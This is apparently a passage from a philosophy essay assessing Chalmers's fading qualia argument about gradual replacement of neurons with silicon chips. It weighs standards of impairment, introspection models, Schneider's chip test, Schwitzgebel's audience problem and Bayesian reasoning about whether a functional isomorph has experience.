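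Block uses the animal against theories that explain what a mental state represents by its biological function. Nicholas Shea, who holds such a theory, replies that if the animal used its estimates only to escape, the supposed estimate of 20 feet would mean 30 feet. But he allows that the animal could be systematically wrong if it also used them for something else, such as reaching. So even his theory doesn't guarantee that a healthy capacity is accurate.

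The standard of sound reasoning looks fairer, because it can be stated without mentioning neurons or organization. A person meets it if she draws sensible conclusions from the evidence she has. Chalmers uses something like this standard to distinguish Joe from patients who deny their blindness. These patients believe they can see, although they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers says that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, and that someone with such damage might believe anything, even that he is Napoleon. The patients confabulate, whereas we can't point to any unusually poor inference in Joe.

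Mogensen thinks Chalmers still has to explain why an unnoticed blindness in Joe would be much harder to accept than these patients' actual blindness. Joe's better reasoning doesn't seem to explain it, because the example of a brain in a vat suggests that good reasoning doesn't protect people from such mistakes.

### The brain in a vat

In Vacchablogga's example, someone moves your brain into a vat overnight and feeds it the usual signals. You might seem to be standing in your kitchen and infer from the smell that the coffee is ready. There is no coffee, but your reasoning and your brain's organization are the same as yesterday. If a rational and healthy person can't be this wrong about her own experience, there must be something special about experience, and we can't learn what it is from Joe's rationality.

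Whether Joe reasons soundly depends on what his evidence is. If it is the signals that reach the parts of his brain that form judgments, he has the same evidence as the person at the game and reasons as well as she does. But the chips could then mislead him about his experience as the vat misleads you about the coffee, and his mistake is no more surprising than yours. If his evidence is instead the experience itself, he has evidence of pale pink and concludes that he is seeing bright red. That would be surprising in a good reasoner, but someone who does this isn't reasoning well. Chalmers needs a good reasoner whose mistake is surprising, and Joe isn't one on either account of his evidence.

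This also weakens Tye's version of the argument. Block quotes Tye as finding it hard to believe that a fully rational being could be radically mistaken about his own experience, and counts ten appeals to plausibility in Tye's discussion. Tye is talking about the being at the end of the replacement, who corresponds to Robot. Tye suggests that "rational conscious beings" don't make such mistakes, but that principle applies to Robot only if Robot is conscious. If it just seems implausible that someone fully rational could be so wrong, the vat case gives us a reason to distrust that reaction.

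### Reliability in familiar conditions

We could instead call a capacity unimpaired if it is reliable in the conditions in which it developed. Your senses are still unimpaired in the vat, since they would be accurate in a real kitchen. Similarly, a good compass points the wrong way next to a strong magnet, but it doesn't need repair. This standard is close to Chalmers's remark that in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately if they aren't distracted or irrational.

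Human introspection developed in living brains. Someone with a biological view will say that a living brain is one of the conditions under which we should expect introspection to be accurate. Joe doesn't meet that condition, so his introspection could be working properly and still mislead him. A functionalist will say the conditions are only things like being awake and paying attention. Joe meets those, so we should expect him to be right. An undecided person doesn't know whether the chips affect introspection as a magnet affects a compass, or matter as little as a new case for the compass, so she can't say how surprising Joe's mistake would be.

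Using Joe's own history to decide whether he is impaired gives an odd result if he has been half silicon all his life. His introspection developed in a half-silicon brain and has never been reliable, so he would count as impaired even though nothing had ever happened to him.

To illustrate the limits of familiar cases, Block imagines texting himself that he has just run out of milk. The message is good evidence that he used to have milk. But if the world had come into existence a fraction of a second ago, with all the apparent traces of a past, the message would be misleading, and so would every other record. Such massive unreliability has no familiar precedent, but it is still possible.

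Chalmers would agree that it is possible. He claims only that Joe is implausible, and he uses almost the same example, a world five minutes old, as something we needn't take seriously. But while we have no reason to suspect that the world is new, any credence in a biological view gives us a reason to suspect that chips could change a person's experience without changing his judgments.

The table compares the four standards. They agree about the brain in the vat and the patient who denies his blindness.

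| Standard for being unimpaired | Brain in a vat | Patient who denies blindness | Joe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same functional organization as a healthy person | Unimpaired | Impaired | Unimpaired |
| Parts do what they evolved to do | Unimpaired | Impaired | Impaired, unless the chips inherit a function that doesn't require accuracy |
| Sound reasoning from the evidence | Unimpaired | Impaired, on Chalmers's account | Unimpaired if his evidence is the signals; impaired if it is the experience |
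| Reliable in the conditions where the capacity developed | Unimpaired | Impaired | Unsettled until we know whether living tissue is one of the conditions |

Because of this agreement, we can't choose between the standards by asking which fits how we already talk about health. Sound reasoning is the most neutral of the four, and it doesn't make Joe's error implausible.

### Can introspection receive false inputs?

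Beliefs about your own experience may be less open to error than beliefs about the coffee in your kitchen. Your beliefs about the kitchen depend on light and nerve signals, and someone who put your brain in a vat could interfere with these at many points. We would need to know how introspection works to say whether anything could come between an experience and a belief about it.

On a causal model of introspection, the brain process responsible for an experience sends signals to another process, which forms a judgment about the experience. A fuel gauge works in a similar way, and a gauge in perfect order will still show a full tank if it receives the wrong current. Suppose that chips have replaced the neurons in Joe's visual areas. On a biological view, the chips may send the usual signals without the usual experience. If so, healthy neurons elsewhere will form a false judgment, as a brain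 in a vat does. A functionalist who accepts the causal model can deny that the signals are misleading only if he already believes that the experience accompanies them no matter what sends them.

On the other model, we are directly acquainted with our experiences. When you attend to a headache, you are aware of the headache itself, not of a signal that might have arrived without it. Brie Gertler's *Renewed Acquaintance* defends a version of this model in which, for some introspective judgments, the experience itself is part of the person's grasp of it. The idea comes from Bertrand Russell, but Gertler's version claims less about what we can know.

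According to Bayne's *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* that our judgments about our experiences are certain because we are acquainted with those experiences. Chalmers thinks the rival explanation, that a reliable process produces these judgments, can't account for their certainty because a reliable process can still make mistakes. Bayne argues that Chalmers can't sustain his claim that acquaintance explains the certainty better.

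Vacchablogga used the vat to argue that rationality could guarantee contact with your own experience only if your rationality or your functional states determined that experience. If Chalmers is right, acquaintance could be another source of contact, which Chalmers's argument has been missing. Acquaintance concerns the relation between an experience and the person who has it, and someone could believe in it without having any view about silicon.

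But the comparison with a brain in a vat is hard to combine with the rest of the case against Joe, because Joe would be acquainted with faded pink, or directly aware of it. If this acquaintance shapes his judgment, he judges correctly that he is experiencing faded pink, whatever he says aloud, and he isn't out of touch with his experience. Chalmers gave an account of this kind in 2003 for some of our beliefs about experience. If functional organization fixes Joe's judgment instead, he believes that he is experiencing bright red while being directly aware of faded pink. His error is stranger than yours would be in the vat, because you wouldn't be directly aware of the vat. He is also a poor example of a rational person, since he disregards the best evidence anyone could have.

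Chalmers could say that this is the absurdity he had in mind, since Joe thinks like a sensible person yet ignores what is directly before him. That reply works only if acquaintance brings correct judgment with it, and it doesn't always. You can be directly aware of a starry sky without being able to judge whether you are seeing forty stars or fifty. Joe's mistakes are much cruder, so they need another explanation. A defender of a biological view could say that the link between experience and judgment also depends on living tissue, and that the chips have broken it. Gertler's thesis covers only some introspective judgments, so it doesn't rule this out.

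### Can the argument be patched?

Mogensen understands why Block objects to defining pathology only by functional organization. But he finds it obvious that something bizarre is going on in Joe's case, and he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument, though he doesn't offer a repair himself.

A system can be impaired even when none of its parts is faulty. Suppose a thermometer sends the temperature in Fahrenheit to a heating controller designed for Celsius. When the room is at 50°F, the controller processes the reading as 50°C and leaves the heating off. The house stays cold even though both devices work as designed. So we can't conclude that Joe is unimpaired just because his remaining neurons are healthy and each chip does what its makers intended.

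A better fix is to drop the word "unimpaired." When people are badly wrong about their own experience, they also seem to function differently. Patients who deny their blindness confabulate, and patients who deny their paralysis fall. Chalmers also notes that our functioning changes when experience fades in ordinary life, as when we fall asleep. He could therefore replace his premise with the claim that if a conscious being is massively wrong about its experience, its functional organization differs from that of anyone who is right. Joe has the same organization as the person at the game, who is right about her experience, so the new premise rules him out. It still doesn't apply to Robot unless he is conscious, so it doesn't assume the conclusion, and it avoids Block's charge because it includes no claim about what health is.

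The evidence for it is weak because we find out about these errors only through confabulation, falls and strange answers. If some errors had no such signs, we would never have noticed them, and the record would look just as it does now. So the known cases can't show that every such error produces signs.

Chalmers might answer that we shouldn't believe in silent errors without evidence of them. That is reasonable for people with ordinary brains, and most defenders of biological views could agree. But they have a specific reason to expect silent errors once chips replace neurons, and it doesn't apply to ordinary brains. So this answer should persuade an undecided person only to the extent that she already doubts that reason.

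## Does what we know of ordinary people extend to a partly silicon brain?

Chalmers bases his premise about Joe on how well attentive, rational people know their own experience. He then applies the same standard to any sentient, rational being with no functional pathology. Even if we set aside what counts as a pathology, he has extended a claim about people with living brains to beings whose brains are partly silicon.

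Suppose the people of a coastal town have only boiled water in metal pots, and know that it boils at 100°C. One family takes its pots to a house 3,000 metres up a mountain, and another stays by the sea and buys a glass pot. Both expect their water to boil at 100°C. The family with the glass pot is right, but on the mountain the water boils at about 90°C. Neither family could have learned from the town's experience which change would matter, because nobody there had boiled water at a different altitude or in a pot made of anything but metal.

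Our experience of self-knowledge has the same limitation, because everyone we have checked had both a human kind of organization and a living brain.

### Even odds stay even

Consider two hypotheses about what keeps a conscious being's judgments about its experience accurate. On the organization hypothesis, the right functional organization is enough. On the tissue hypothesis, it takes the right organization and living brain tissue, so a conscious being with chips in much of its brain would probably be wrong about its experience. Suppose an undecided person gives each a probability of 50%. Bayes's rule says how evidence should change her odds:

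new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on the organization hypothesis ÷ its probability on the tissue hypothesis)

Healthy, attentive people are broadly right about their own experience. Since they have both the organization and the tissue, this evidence has a probability near 1 under either hypothesis and barely changes the odds between them. If the probability were 0.99 under the organization hypothesis and 0.97 under the tissue hypothesis, the evidence would raise the organization hypothesis only from 50% to 50.5%.

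Suppose Joe is certain to be right if the organization hypothesis is true and has a 20% chance of being right if the tissue hypothesis is true. She should then give a probability of 60% to his being right (half of 100% plus half of 20%). Considering how well people know themselves doesn't change that figure. It leaves a 40% chance that Joe is wrong, which is too high for Chalmers, who needs Joe's error to be implausible.

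Studying more ordinary people wouldn't show whether what we know of them extends to a partly silicon brain, because they all have living brains. Studying patients wouldn't help much either. Patients who deny their blindness have living tissue but damaged organization, and their judgments fail. This shows that organization matters, which is already part of the tissue hypothesis, but not that organization would be enough without living tissue.

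Every generalization goes beyond the cases we have checked. Nobody has tested whether people born on a Tuesday in Lima know their own experience, but we expect that they do because we have no reason to think that the day or place of birth matters to self-knowledge. The undecided person can't extend the generalization to Joe so easily, because she already takes seriously a view on which the material of the brain matters to experience. If she had given the tissue hypothesis only 1%, she would confidently expect Joe to be right, but her confidence would come from her starting odds, not from what we know of ordinary people. Chalmers could argue that those odds should favour the organization hypothesis, perhaps because it is simpler, but that would be a different argument from an appeal to familiar cases.

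Chalmers does mention that the material of ordinary brains varies in one way, as the molecules in our neurons change from moment to moment while the neurons keep their functions. If experience depended on such details, he says, our experiences might be changing drastically all the time without our noticing. We don't believe this, because we think we would notice. He sees no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should matter if these smaller changes don't.

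A defender of a biological view can point out that a neuron that exchanges its molecules for others of the same kinds is still a living neuron with the same chemistry, while a chip is not. Both hypotheses predict that our experience will remain stable through this exchange of molecules, so its stability doesn't favour either of them.

### The audience problem

Schwitzgebel's objection concerns the people Chalmers wants to convince. He first developed it with David Billy Udell against a test for machine consciousness proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) call it an audience problem, because people who doubt silicon consciousness enough to want the test should also doubt its results. Schwitzgebel applied the objection to Chalmers in a December 2022 blog post and developed it further in October 2024.

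In the 2024 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, the undecided person distrusts Robot's reports, because if she trusted them she wouldn't need an argument. She may think Robot introspects and gets the wrong answer. Or she may think introspection requires an experience to introspect, in which case Robot doesn't introspect and his words come from some other process. Schwitzgebel allows for both views, so his objection doesn't depend on whether introspection can be mistaken. He has long argued that ordinary human introspection is highly unreliable, but he doesn't rely on that here.

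The series runs from the original person, r0, to Robot, rn. The last system before Robot has one neuron left, and it would be strange to trust that system but distrust Robot when they differ by a single cell. Chalmers could answer that if experience fades, it has probably gone by then, so this system, like Robot, would not be a conscious being in error. Schwitzgebel therefore picks two systems nearer the middle.

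Suppose, for illustration, that chips replace 1% of the brain at each of 100 stages. Suppose also that if Robot has no experience, r70 has none either, while r65 may still have a little. The undecided person should distrust r70 for the same reason that she distrusts Robot. But r65 says the same things as r70 and differs from it in only 5% of its brain, so it isn't clear why she should be confident in r65. She could extend her trust forward from the human being or her distrust back from Robot, but the setup gives her no way to decide how far to go in either direction.

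This reasoning doesn't show that r65 is wrong about its experience, because small differences between neighbours would be just as good a reason to trust r1, r2 and everyone after them, including Robot. But Schwitzgebel doesn't need to show that. Chalmers is trying to persuade the person, so he has to give her a reason to favour trust over distrust, and equally good reasons for both won't change her mind.

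### What might Joe have that Robot lacks?

One obvious difference is that Joe is conscious, since that is part of the description of his case. In a comment on the 2022 post, Alex Popescu argues that some of Chalmers's opponents should therefore accept that Joe really introspects. They grant that he has experiences, and they think that beliefs about experience are partly composed of the experience they are about.

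Joe may well introspect some of his experiences. But on this account, a true introspective judgment that he is having a bright red experience would contain a bright red experience, and by hypothesis he has none. His claim to have one must therefore come from some other process. So knowing that Joe is conscious isn't enough to tell us whether a particular claim he makes about his experience comes from introspection.

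Joe also has living neurons, perhaps including the ones he uses to introspect. But on the causal model of introspection, he will form a false judgment even with those neurons healthy if chips elsewhere send them the usual signals without the usual experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with an imaginary introspection module that queries other brain regions about what the person is feeling and receives the usual thirst signal from a chip. They add that if surgeons replace the module itself, the person may no longer be introspecting at all.

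The introspective module is a simplification, and the objection doesn't depend on it. Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that whatever causes lead to a person's reports about his experience will produce the same reports after the replacement, whether or not the experience remains. He concludes that gradual replacement may be the kind of situation in which we should expect such reports to fail. So if Joe's experience does fade, we don't need a separate fault to explain why he gets it wrong, because his error follows from the fading and the way the chips work.

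A third difference is that Joe is closer than Robot to an ordinary human being. This would matter more if experience always faded near the beginning of the series, when the brain was still almost entirely neural. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume that it would. They add that introspection might tend to miss even an early change.

Schneider's test assumes that someone who moves through the series in small steps could keep checking himself and would catch any loss. Chalmers doesn't rely on this assumption, since Joe may have been half silicon all his life. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that gradual change sometimes makes errors more likely. For example, a man who loses his hearing over twenty years may think that everyone around him has started to mumble.

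### Does Chalmers rely on Joe's word?

Schneider's test depends on what its subjects report, so it makes sense to ask whether we should trust them. Chalmers may not need anyone to trust Joe. He argues that if Joe's experience were faint, a conscious and rational being would be massively wrong about his own experience, and that this is implausible. Joe's words help to show what he would be wrong about, but Chalmers doesn't argue that the experience must be vivid because Joe says it is.

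This is the best reply to Schwitzgebel, and it answers part of his objection. We can consistently distrust Robot's reports and think that conscious beings are rarely mistaken about what they feel. If you hear "I'm in terrible pain" from an answering machine, you don't conclude that the machine is in pain or start to doubt people who say it in person. The machine isn't conscious, so its message isn't a case of a conscious being making a mistake. If Robot has no experience, the same is true of his reports, and they can't count against a claim about conscious beings.

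The reply also explains why r65 and r70 might deserve different treatment even though their brains are so similar. If r65 has a little experience, its false claims are the mistakes of a conscious being, so Chalmers's principle applies to it. The principle doesn't apply to r70 if r70 has no experience, and in that case its false claims are no more troubling than Robot's.

But we still need a reason to accept the principle for beings like r65. Schwitzgebel says Chalmers can't settle this by appealing to the general reliability of human introspection and the lack of functional differences between the systems. He is right about this because, as the odds example shows, we would expect human introspection to be this reliable whether or not accurate judgment depends on living tissue.

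Suppose the undecided person gives a 40% probability to experience fading along the series. On a functional account of judgment, if experience fades, some conscious being in the series is massively wrong about its own experience, so she can't give such an error a probability below 40%. Perhaps, before thinking about this, she would have said 2%. Chalmers has then achieved something by showing her that her opinions conflict. She can resolve the conflict by giving up either the 40% or the 2%, and she should keep whichever has better support.

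If she based the 2% on what she knows of ordinary people, she should give it up, because that knowledge isn't evidence about half-silicon brains. If she has some other reason to think that no conscious being could be so wrong, she may keep it and conclude that experience probably doesn't fade. So Chalmers can answer the charge that he trusts Joe and distrusts Robot for no reason, but he still has to give her a reason for the 2% that doesn't depend on what we know of ordinary people.

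### Schneider's chip test

It would be better to settle the matter by experiment, and Schneider (2016) suggests how in a reply on Schwitzgebel's blog. She asks you to imagine that it is 2045 and you are awake while surgeons upgrade your ageing brain, replacing a part responsible for some aspect of your consciousness with a chip. If you lose part of your visual field, you will probably notice, and that would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong material. If engineers tried for years and never produced a chip that worked, we should perhaps conclude that the material can't support consciousness. If the chips did work, we would know that the material can support consciousness in the right surroundings, but we would still have to ask whether any particular machine made of it had the right organization.

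Udell and Schwitzgebel describe a more careful version from Schneider's 2019 book *Artificial You*. Chips replace parts of a subject's brain one at a time, and after each replacement she checks whether anything is missing from her experience. Schneider trusts the reports of a person who has just had one small part replaced, but not those of a person whose brain is entirely silicon. Each chip has to be smaller than any region that the theories under consideration treat as the basis of consciousness, so that losses would appear bit by bit. If the subject reaches the end without detecting a loss, the chips have passed. A failure is less conclusive, because the surgeons might have connected a good chip badly.

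Schneider recognizes that someone could build a "sham" chip, which would make the subject believe she still had an experience she had lost. She thinks this would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so we would probably know about it. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer that someone could build a sham chip without intending to deceive anyone. Engineers who want a good replacement will try to make the chip send the same signals as the tissue it replaces, including the signals that the rest of the brain uses to judge what the person is experiencing. If silicon can't support experience, a chip that does this is a sham chip.

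### Why both hypotheses predict the same report

Schneider doesn't expect real chips to be functional isomorphs of brain tissue. Chalmers's argument is about systems that are, and we can work out the result of the test for those systems in advance. Each chip sends the signals the old neuron would have sent, so the subject says what she would have said without the operation, whatever happens to her experience.

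Chalmers accepts this about his own companion experiment with the switch. If silicon gave him a different experience, the apple on his desk might change from red to blue and back as someone flipped the switch. He says we could perform the experiment in principle, but it would be pointless because "we know what the result will be": he would report a constant shade of red. He adds that this result would leave him even more convinced that organization determines experience, and that although it wouldn't be proof, it would be hard to dispute seriously.

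These remarks don't fit together well. If we know the result in advance because the setup guarantees it, then the biological view predicts it as firmly as Chalmers's view does. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the subject's report should leave everyone's odds unchanged. Chalmers can still say it would be very strange for an apple's colour to change in front of an attentive person without her noticing. But that is the same appeal to plausibility as before, and flipping a real switch wouldn't strengthen it.

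*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) describes a similar problem for experiments on consciousness in general. Researchers usually infer what a person is experiencing from her reports or behaviour, and compare this with what a theory predicts from the workings of her brain. The paper points out that many systems with very different internal workings give the same outputs for the same inputs. If we replace one such system with another, the inferred experience stays the same, but the theory's prediction may change. The paper concludes that if researchers' inferences are independent of the theories they are testing, most contemporary theories of consciousness are already false. It attributes this problem to how the field relies on reports, not to any particular theory.

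The replacement series is an exchange of this kind. An experimenter who takes the subject's reports as a measure of her experience will conclude that her experience survives and that the biological view is wrong. But on that view, the reports are a good measure only while the brain is alive. The experimenter has therefore assumed the point in dispute, that the reports are still a good measure after the chips go in.

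### Would it help to have the operation yourself?

The operation may not settle the question even for the patient. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a patient who advocates integrated information theory and has his neurons replaced one at a time by simulated ones. The argument given by Tononi and his fellow theorist Christof Koch implies that his consciousness should gradually fade. But his behaviour stays the same, so he will insist that he is conscious.

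If a prominent opponent came out of surgery and said this, it would be dramatic, but it wouldn't be evidence for either side, because both sides should have predicted it.

Suppose you are the patient, and before the operation you resolve to believe that organization is sufficient for experience if you find afterwards that nothing has changed. On a functional account of judgment, you can predict that you will judge that nothing has changed. You would make the same judgment even if your experience had faded to almost nothing, so your test can only favor the view that organization is sufficient.

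After the operation, you look at a tomato and judge that it looks as bright as ever. If your evidence consists only of such judgments, you have learned nothing about whether your experience survived, because you would have made the same ones if it had faded. If your evidence includes the experience itself, and the experience has survived, you have some evidence that nobody else has, and you may even know that your experience has survived. But you couldn't use this evidence to persuade an undecided person, who knows that you would believe and say you had it even if your experience had faded.

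Comparing the tomato with your memory of tomatoes before the operation doesn't help, because your judgment about whether they look alike also comes from processes that the chips leave unchanged. Schwitzgebel notes that something like this may happen on a small scale in ordinary life. You look at a shade of maroon, blink, and then see a very slightly different maroon, but you don't notice because your memory and concepts for colours aren't fine enough to register the change. A change from red to green would be far larger, but you might also miss it because you would have no way to register or remember the difference.

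If you had the operation yourself and ended up like Searle's horrified patient, you would know something that others couldn't learn from your reports. But there is little reason to expect this to happen to a functional isomorph.

### What a changed report would show

Suppose instead that the subject says, "Something is wrong, the left side has gone dark." Speech is behaviour, so the chip has changed how she functions, and she is not an isomorph of the person she was. Her report therefore doesn't count against organizational invariance, which concerns only isomorphs. She may well have lost some experience, but an injury that removed the same brain signals might have caused the same loss without any silicon.

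If every chip that anyone made had this effect, we would learn that neurons do something important that the chips don't copy. This discovery about how neurons function would support the view that exact replacements are out of reach. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel lists reasons from Rosa Cao to expect this. The speed of a signal depends on the lengths of the cell's branches, and small differences in timing can have large consequences. Each cell membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond differently to different chemicals. Many changes also build up inside a cell without making it fire immediately. He concludes that probably only another living neuron could match all this.

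Reports about imperfect chips could still be weak evidence about experience. An undecided person may think that whatever in a neuron matters for experience probably also affects its signals to some degree. If so, a rough copy that loses the experience is slightly more likely to disturb the signals than one that preserves it. The table gives invented probabilities for what the subject would say. The last column gives the resulting probability that chips preserve experience, for someone who started at 50%.

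| Chip and report | Probability if chips preserve experience | Probability if they don't | New probability that they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough copy, "nothing has changed" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Rough copy, "something is missing" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 44% |
| Very good copy, "nothing has changed" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 50.3% |
| Exact copy, "nothing has changed" | 1 | 1 | 50% |

So the better the copy, the less we learn about experience from a subject's report of no change. Engineers who improved a chip until nobody complained would remove the functional differences that could have made the test informative about experience. They would still learn that the chip works. Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test could be useful for checking this, especially to theorists who care about a brain's internal organization as well as its behaviour, because a gradual procedure might reveal faults that an outside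 observer would miss.

Researchers could also look for signs of experience other than reports. Schwitzgebel describes a proposal by Tim Bayne, Nicholas Shea and Andy McKilliam to develop such measures gradually, much as scientists developed thermometers by starting from the sensation of heat and then correcting it. One candidate is the ability to learn that one stimulus follows another after a gap in time, which some researchers think people can do only when they consciously perceive the stimuli. An isomorph would learn this as well as the original person, so Robot would qualify as conscious by this test. Another candidate is widespread neural activity about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Robot has the same pattern of activity at the same moment, but in chips. Researchers would have to decide whether activity in chips counts before applying this measure to him, and they can't settle that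 by measuring living brains.

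## Is there a premise that both sides could accept?

People who disagree about Robot still agree about many other things, and one of those might settle the dispute. To do that, it must be something both sides accepted before the dispute began, and it must also bear on the point they disagree about.

A neutral premise about Robot has to meet the same two conditions. Someone who holds a biological view must have a reason to accept it before she decides whether Robot has experience. The premise must also make it more or less likely that he does. Human coherence, the premise that ordinary people are broadly right about their experience, meets only the first condition. Almost everyone accepts it, but it doesn't bear on Robot because he isn't an ordinary person. Isomorph coherence does bear on Robot, but someone who doubts that he has experience has no reason to accept it.

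### Simple laws

Scientists prefer laws without arbitrary conditions, and people can share that preference whether or not they think silicon can support consciousness. Chalmers relies on it in several places. For example, his companion argument about switching circuits can't cover an isomorph that runs much faster than a brain, because a fast circuit wouldn't work inside a slow brain. He answers that it would be arbitrary for a change of speed to alter experience if nothing else could.

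The same preference seems to favour Robot, because a law on which the right organization is enough for experience has one condition fewer than a law that also requires living neurons. An undecided person might therefore start with odds of 60 to 40 in favour of organization.

Her opponent can reply that an extra condition isn't arbitrary if it explains something. We think water has to be H2O, and nobody complains that this law mentions chemistry. Block (2002) describes in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* why we accept such identities. H2O molecules attract one another, and as water freezes they form an open lattice that takes up more room than the liquid, which is why ice floats. If we said only that water and H2O always occur together, we would lose part of this explanation. Molten glass also hardens as it cools, but without forming a lattice. We could invent one law to cover both processes,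 but we prefer to say that water freezes and glass does something else. Someone with a biological view can say she distinguishes neurons from chips for the same sort of reason.

This reply shows that a law about chemistry can be a good law, but not that experience obeys one. Chemists can say what the lattice explains, but nobody can yet say what the chemistry of neurons explains about the look of red. Block also points out that experience differs from water. The liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth isn't water, because it isn't H2O. But if a Martian's state felt like something to the Martian, it would be an experience, whatever the Martian was made of. So even a complete chemistry of human experience wouldn't let us determine which other beings have experiences, although we can use the formula H2O to determine which other liquids are water.

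It is also unclear which law is simpler. Chalmers's law applies to organization at a level of detail fine enough to fix behavioural dispositions, and a critic can ask why the laws of experience should depend on that level. Chalmers says that organizational invariance is not a fundamental law and hopes that a more basic theory will imply it, but nobody knows whether that theory will be simple. On the other side, Block notes that if a silicon being shares our pain, then pain is a neural state in us and an electronic state in it. He thinks the only physicalist hypothesis we know how to support is that all conscious beings have a single deep scientific property in common.

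A functionalist will answer that Robot and the person at the basketball game do share one property, their organization. So each side can claim the simpler law, depending on whether we count kinds of organization or kinds of material. The preference for simplicity is neutral, but we can't apply it to Robot until we decide what to count, and that decision is close to the original dispute.

### Stable experience

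Chalmers's switching case suggests another premise, that our experience doesn't change drastically without our noticing. Suppose Chalmers's silicon isomorph sees blue where he sees red. Chalmers considers a series of partly silicon systems between himself and the isomorph, each differing from the next by a tenth of the brain. Ten differences too small to notice couldn't add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences. He keeps these replacements small because replacing half a brain at once might create a new person, who couldn't be expected to notice a change.

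These neighbours differ by one silicon circuit, which surgeons then install as a backup in the head of the one who lacks it. When he flips a switch, the backup takes over from the neural circuit. The apple on his desk changes colour for him, but he doesn't notice, because his organization is the same as if he had left the switch alone.

This case leads Chalmers to worry that the turnover of molecules in our neurons might be changing our experiences all the time. Evolution keeps the neurons' functions steady, but he sees no adaptive reason for their other properties to stay constant. He argues that anyone who gives up the premise for the switching case can no longer use it to dismiss the worry about ordinary life.

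People with biological views have as much reason as anyone to think that tomatoes don't keep changing colour. But this premise bears on Robot only if ordinary molecular change is relevantly like replacement with chips. People with biological views can deny that it is by saying that a neuron remains the same kind of thing when it exchanges its molecules.

Block imagines an even larger change that a neural kind could survive, in which a virus replaces the DNA in an adult's cells with no noticeable effect on consciousness. If we partly understood why human experience was based on a certain rhythm of activity between the cortex and the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain), we could also check whether that rhythm survived the change of DNA.

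The claim about evolution is also weaker than it looks. Neurons work through their chemistry, so whatever keeps their work steady in a living brain will also keep much of their chemistry steady. Similarly, a baker who cares only that the bread tastes the same every day will probably keep buying the same flour.

The premise does rule out some biological views. The look of red can't depend on the exact position of every atom in the visual cortex, or it would never stay the same for long. A defender of a biological view has to choose a kind of material or mechanism that lasts through a lifetime of small changes and is shared by different people and probably many animals. The more variation she allows, the harder it is to explain why chips don't belong to the kind. Block already allows that neurons with different ions might suffice. But a kind broad enough to include those neurons could easily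 exclude a digital chip that uses no ions.

She can even accept that experience varies a little. Chalmers concedes that his argument doesn't rule out a shift between two very similar shades, since nobody would notice a change made up of a few unnoticeable steps. He thinks it would be odd for small shifts to be possible and large ones impossible. It would be less odd if small chemical changes had small effects and only a change of kind had a large one.

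### Would it be luck that we are right?

If Robot judges that his experience is vivid and has none, something other than experience produces his judgment. His organization seems to be enough. But the person he duplicates has the same organization, so it seems to be enough in her case too. It would then be lucky that her judgment is right. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If Robot has no experience, his functional organization explains his judgments about experience without mentioning experience.
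2. People have the same organization, so it explains their judgments in the same way, and experience plays no part.
3. If experience plays no part in explaining people's judgments, those judgments match their experience only by luck.
4. The match is not luck.
5. So Robot has experience.

The fourth step is a good candidate for a neutral premise. Someone with a biological view has as much reason as a functionalist to think she isn't right about her headaches by accident. The argument also doesn't use Joe or the replacement series, so it doesn't depend on whether Joe is impaired or whether anyone should trust him.

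A commenter in an online discussion of Mogensen's paper gives a version of such a premise. The commenter imagines a conscious brain and a simulation of it that isn't conscious. Introspection responds only to the causal structure they share, so both form the same beliefs about experience. The commenter says it would be a "surprising coincidence" if those beliefs were accurate in the brain but not in the simulation.

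Elsewhere in the same discussion of Mogensen's paper, the commenter traces the idea to a coincidence argument for illusionism that Chalmers has written about. Illusionism is the view that experience, as philosophers usually conceive it, only seems to exist. This view also avoids the coincidence, because if nobody has such experience, nobody is right about it by luck. The commenter is inclined to accept illusionism, but Chalmers can't, because his argument begins with a person who really does see bright red.

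Block discusses a related argument about Commander Data, a humanlike android from *Star Trek* whom he imagines with a silicon brain. An objector argues that our experiences help cause our behaviour, so if Data behaves as we do, we should infer that experiences cause his behaviour too. The objector says that refusing this inference means treating experience as making no difference to what anyone does.

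Block answers with two computers that perform the same computations, one using fluid and the other electricity. Fluid drives the hydraulic computer, but we can't infer from this that the electronic one contains fluid. We also can't infer that the fluid does nothing in the hydraulic computer just because the electronic one works without it.

This reply undermines step 2. A description of functional organization specifies the roles the parts play, but not what plays them. If experience is a neural process, that process may cause and explain the person's judgment, even though a state of the chips causes the same judgment in Robot.

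A defender of the argument can improve it by changing the example. Suppose the program makes both machines display the sentence "This machine contains fluid". In the hydraulic machine the sentence is true, and the fluid even drives the display. But the machine would have displayed the same sentence if it had run on electricity, so it isn't detecting fluid. The commenter similarly objects that introspection gives the brain no better reason to believe it has experience than it gives the simulation.

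Whether the hydraulic machine is right by luck depends on where its program came from. If an engineer saw the fluid inside the machine and wrote the sentence to describe it, the machine is not right by luck. If another engineer later copied the program into the electronic machine, the copying explains why that machine is wrong. But if the first engineer had chosen the sentence at random, the hydraulic machine would be right by luck.

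A defender of a biological view can say that people are like the machine whose engineer looked inside. Our ways of judging experience developed in living brains, which, on her view, had experiences to judge. Natural selection acted on differences among those brains, not on differences between neurons and equivalent chips. A person whose brain stopped registering its own pain would usually have behaved differently, perhaps by leaving a hand in the fire. Robot makes the same judgments as we do because someone copied a brain in which they were accurate. The match between our experiences and our judgments therefore needn't be a coincidence, though she still has to explain how experience shaped those judgments.

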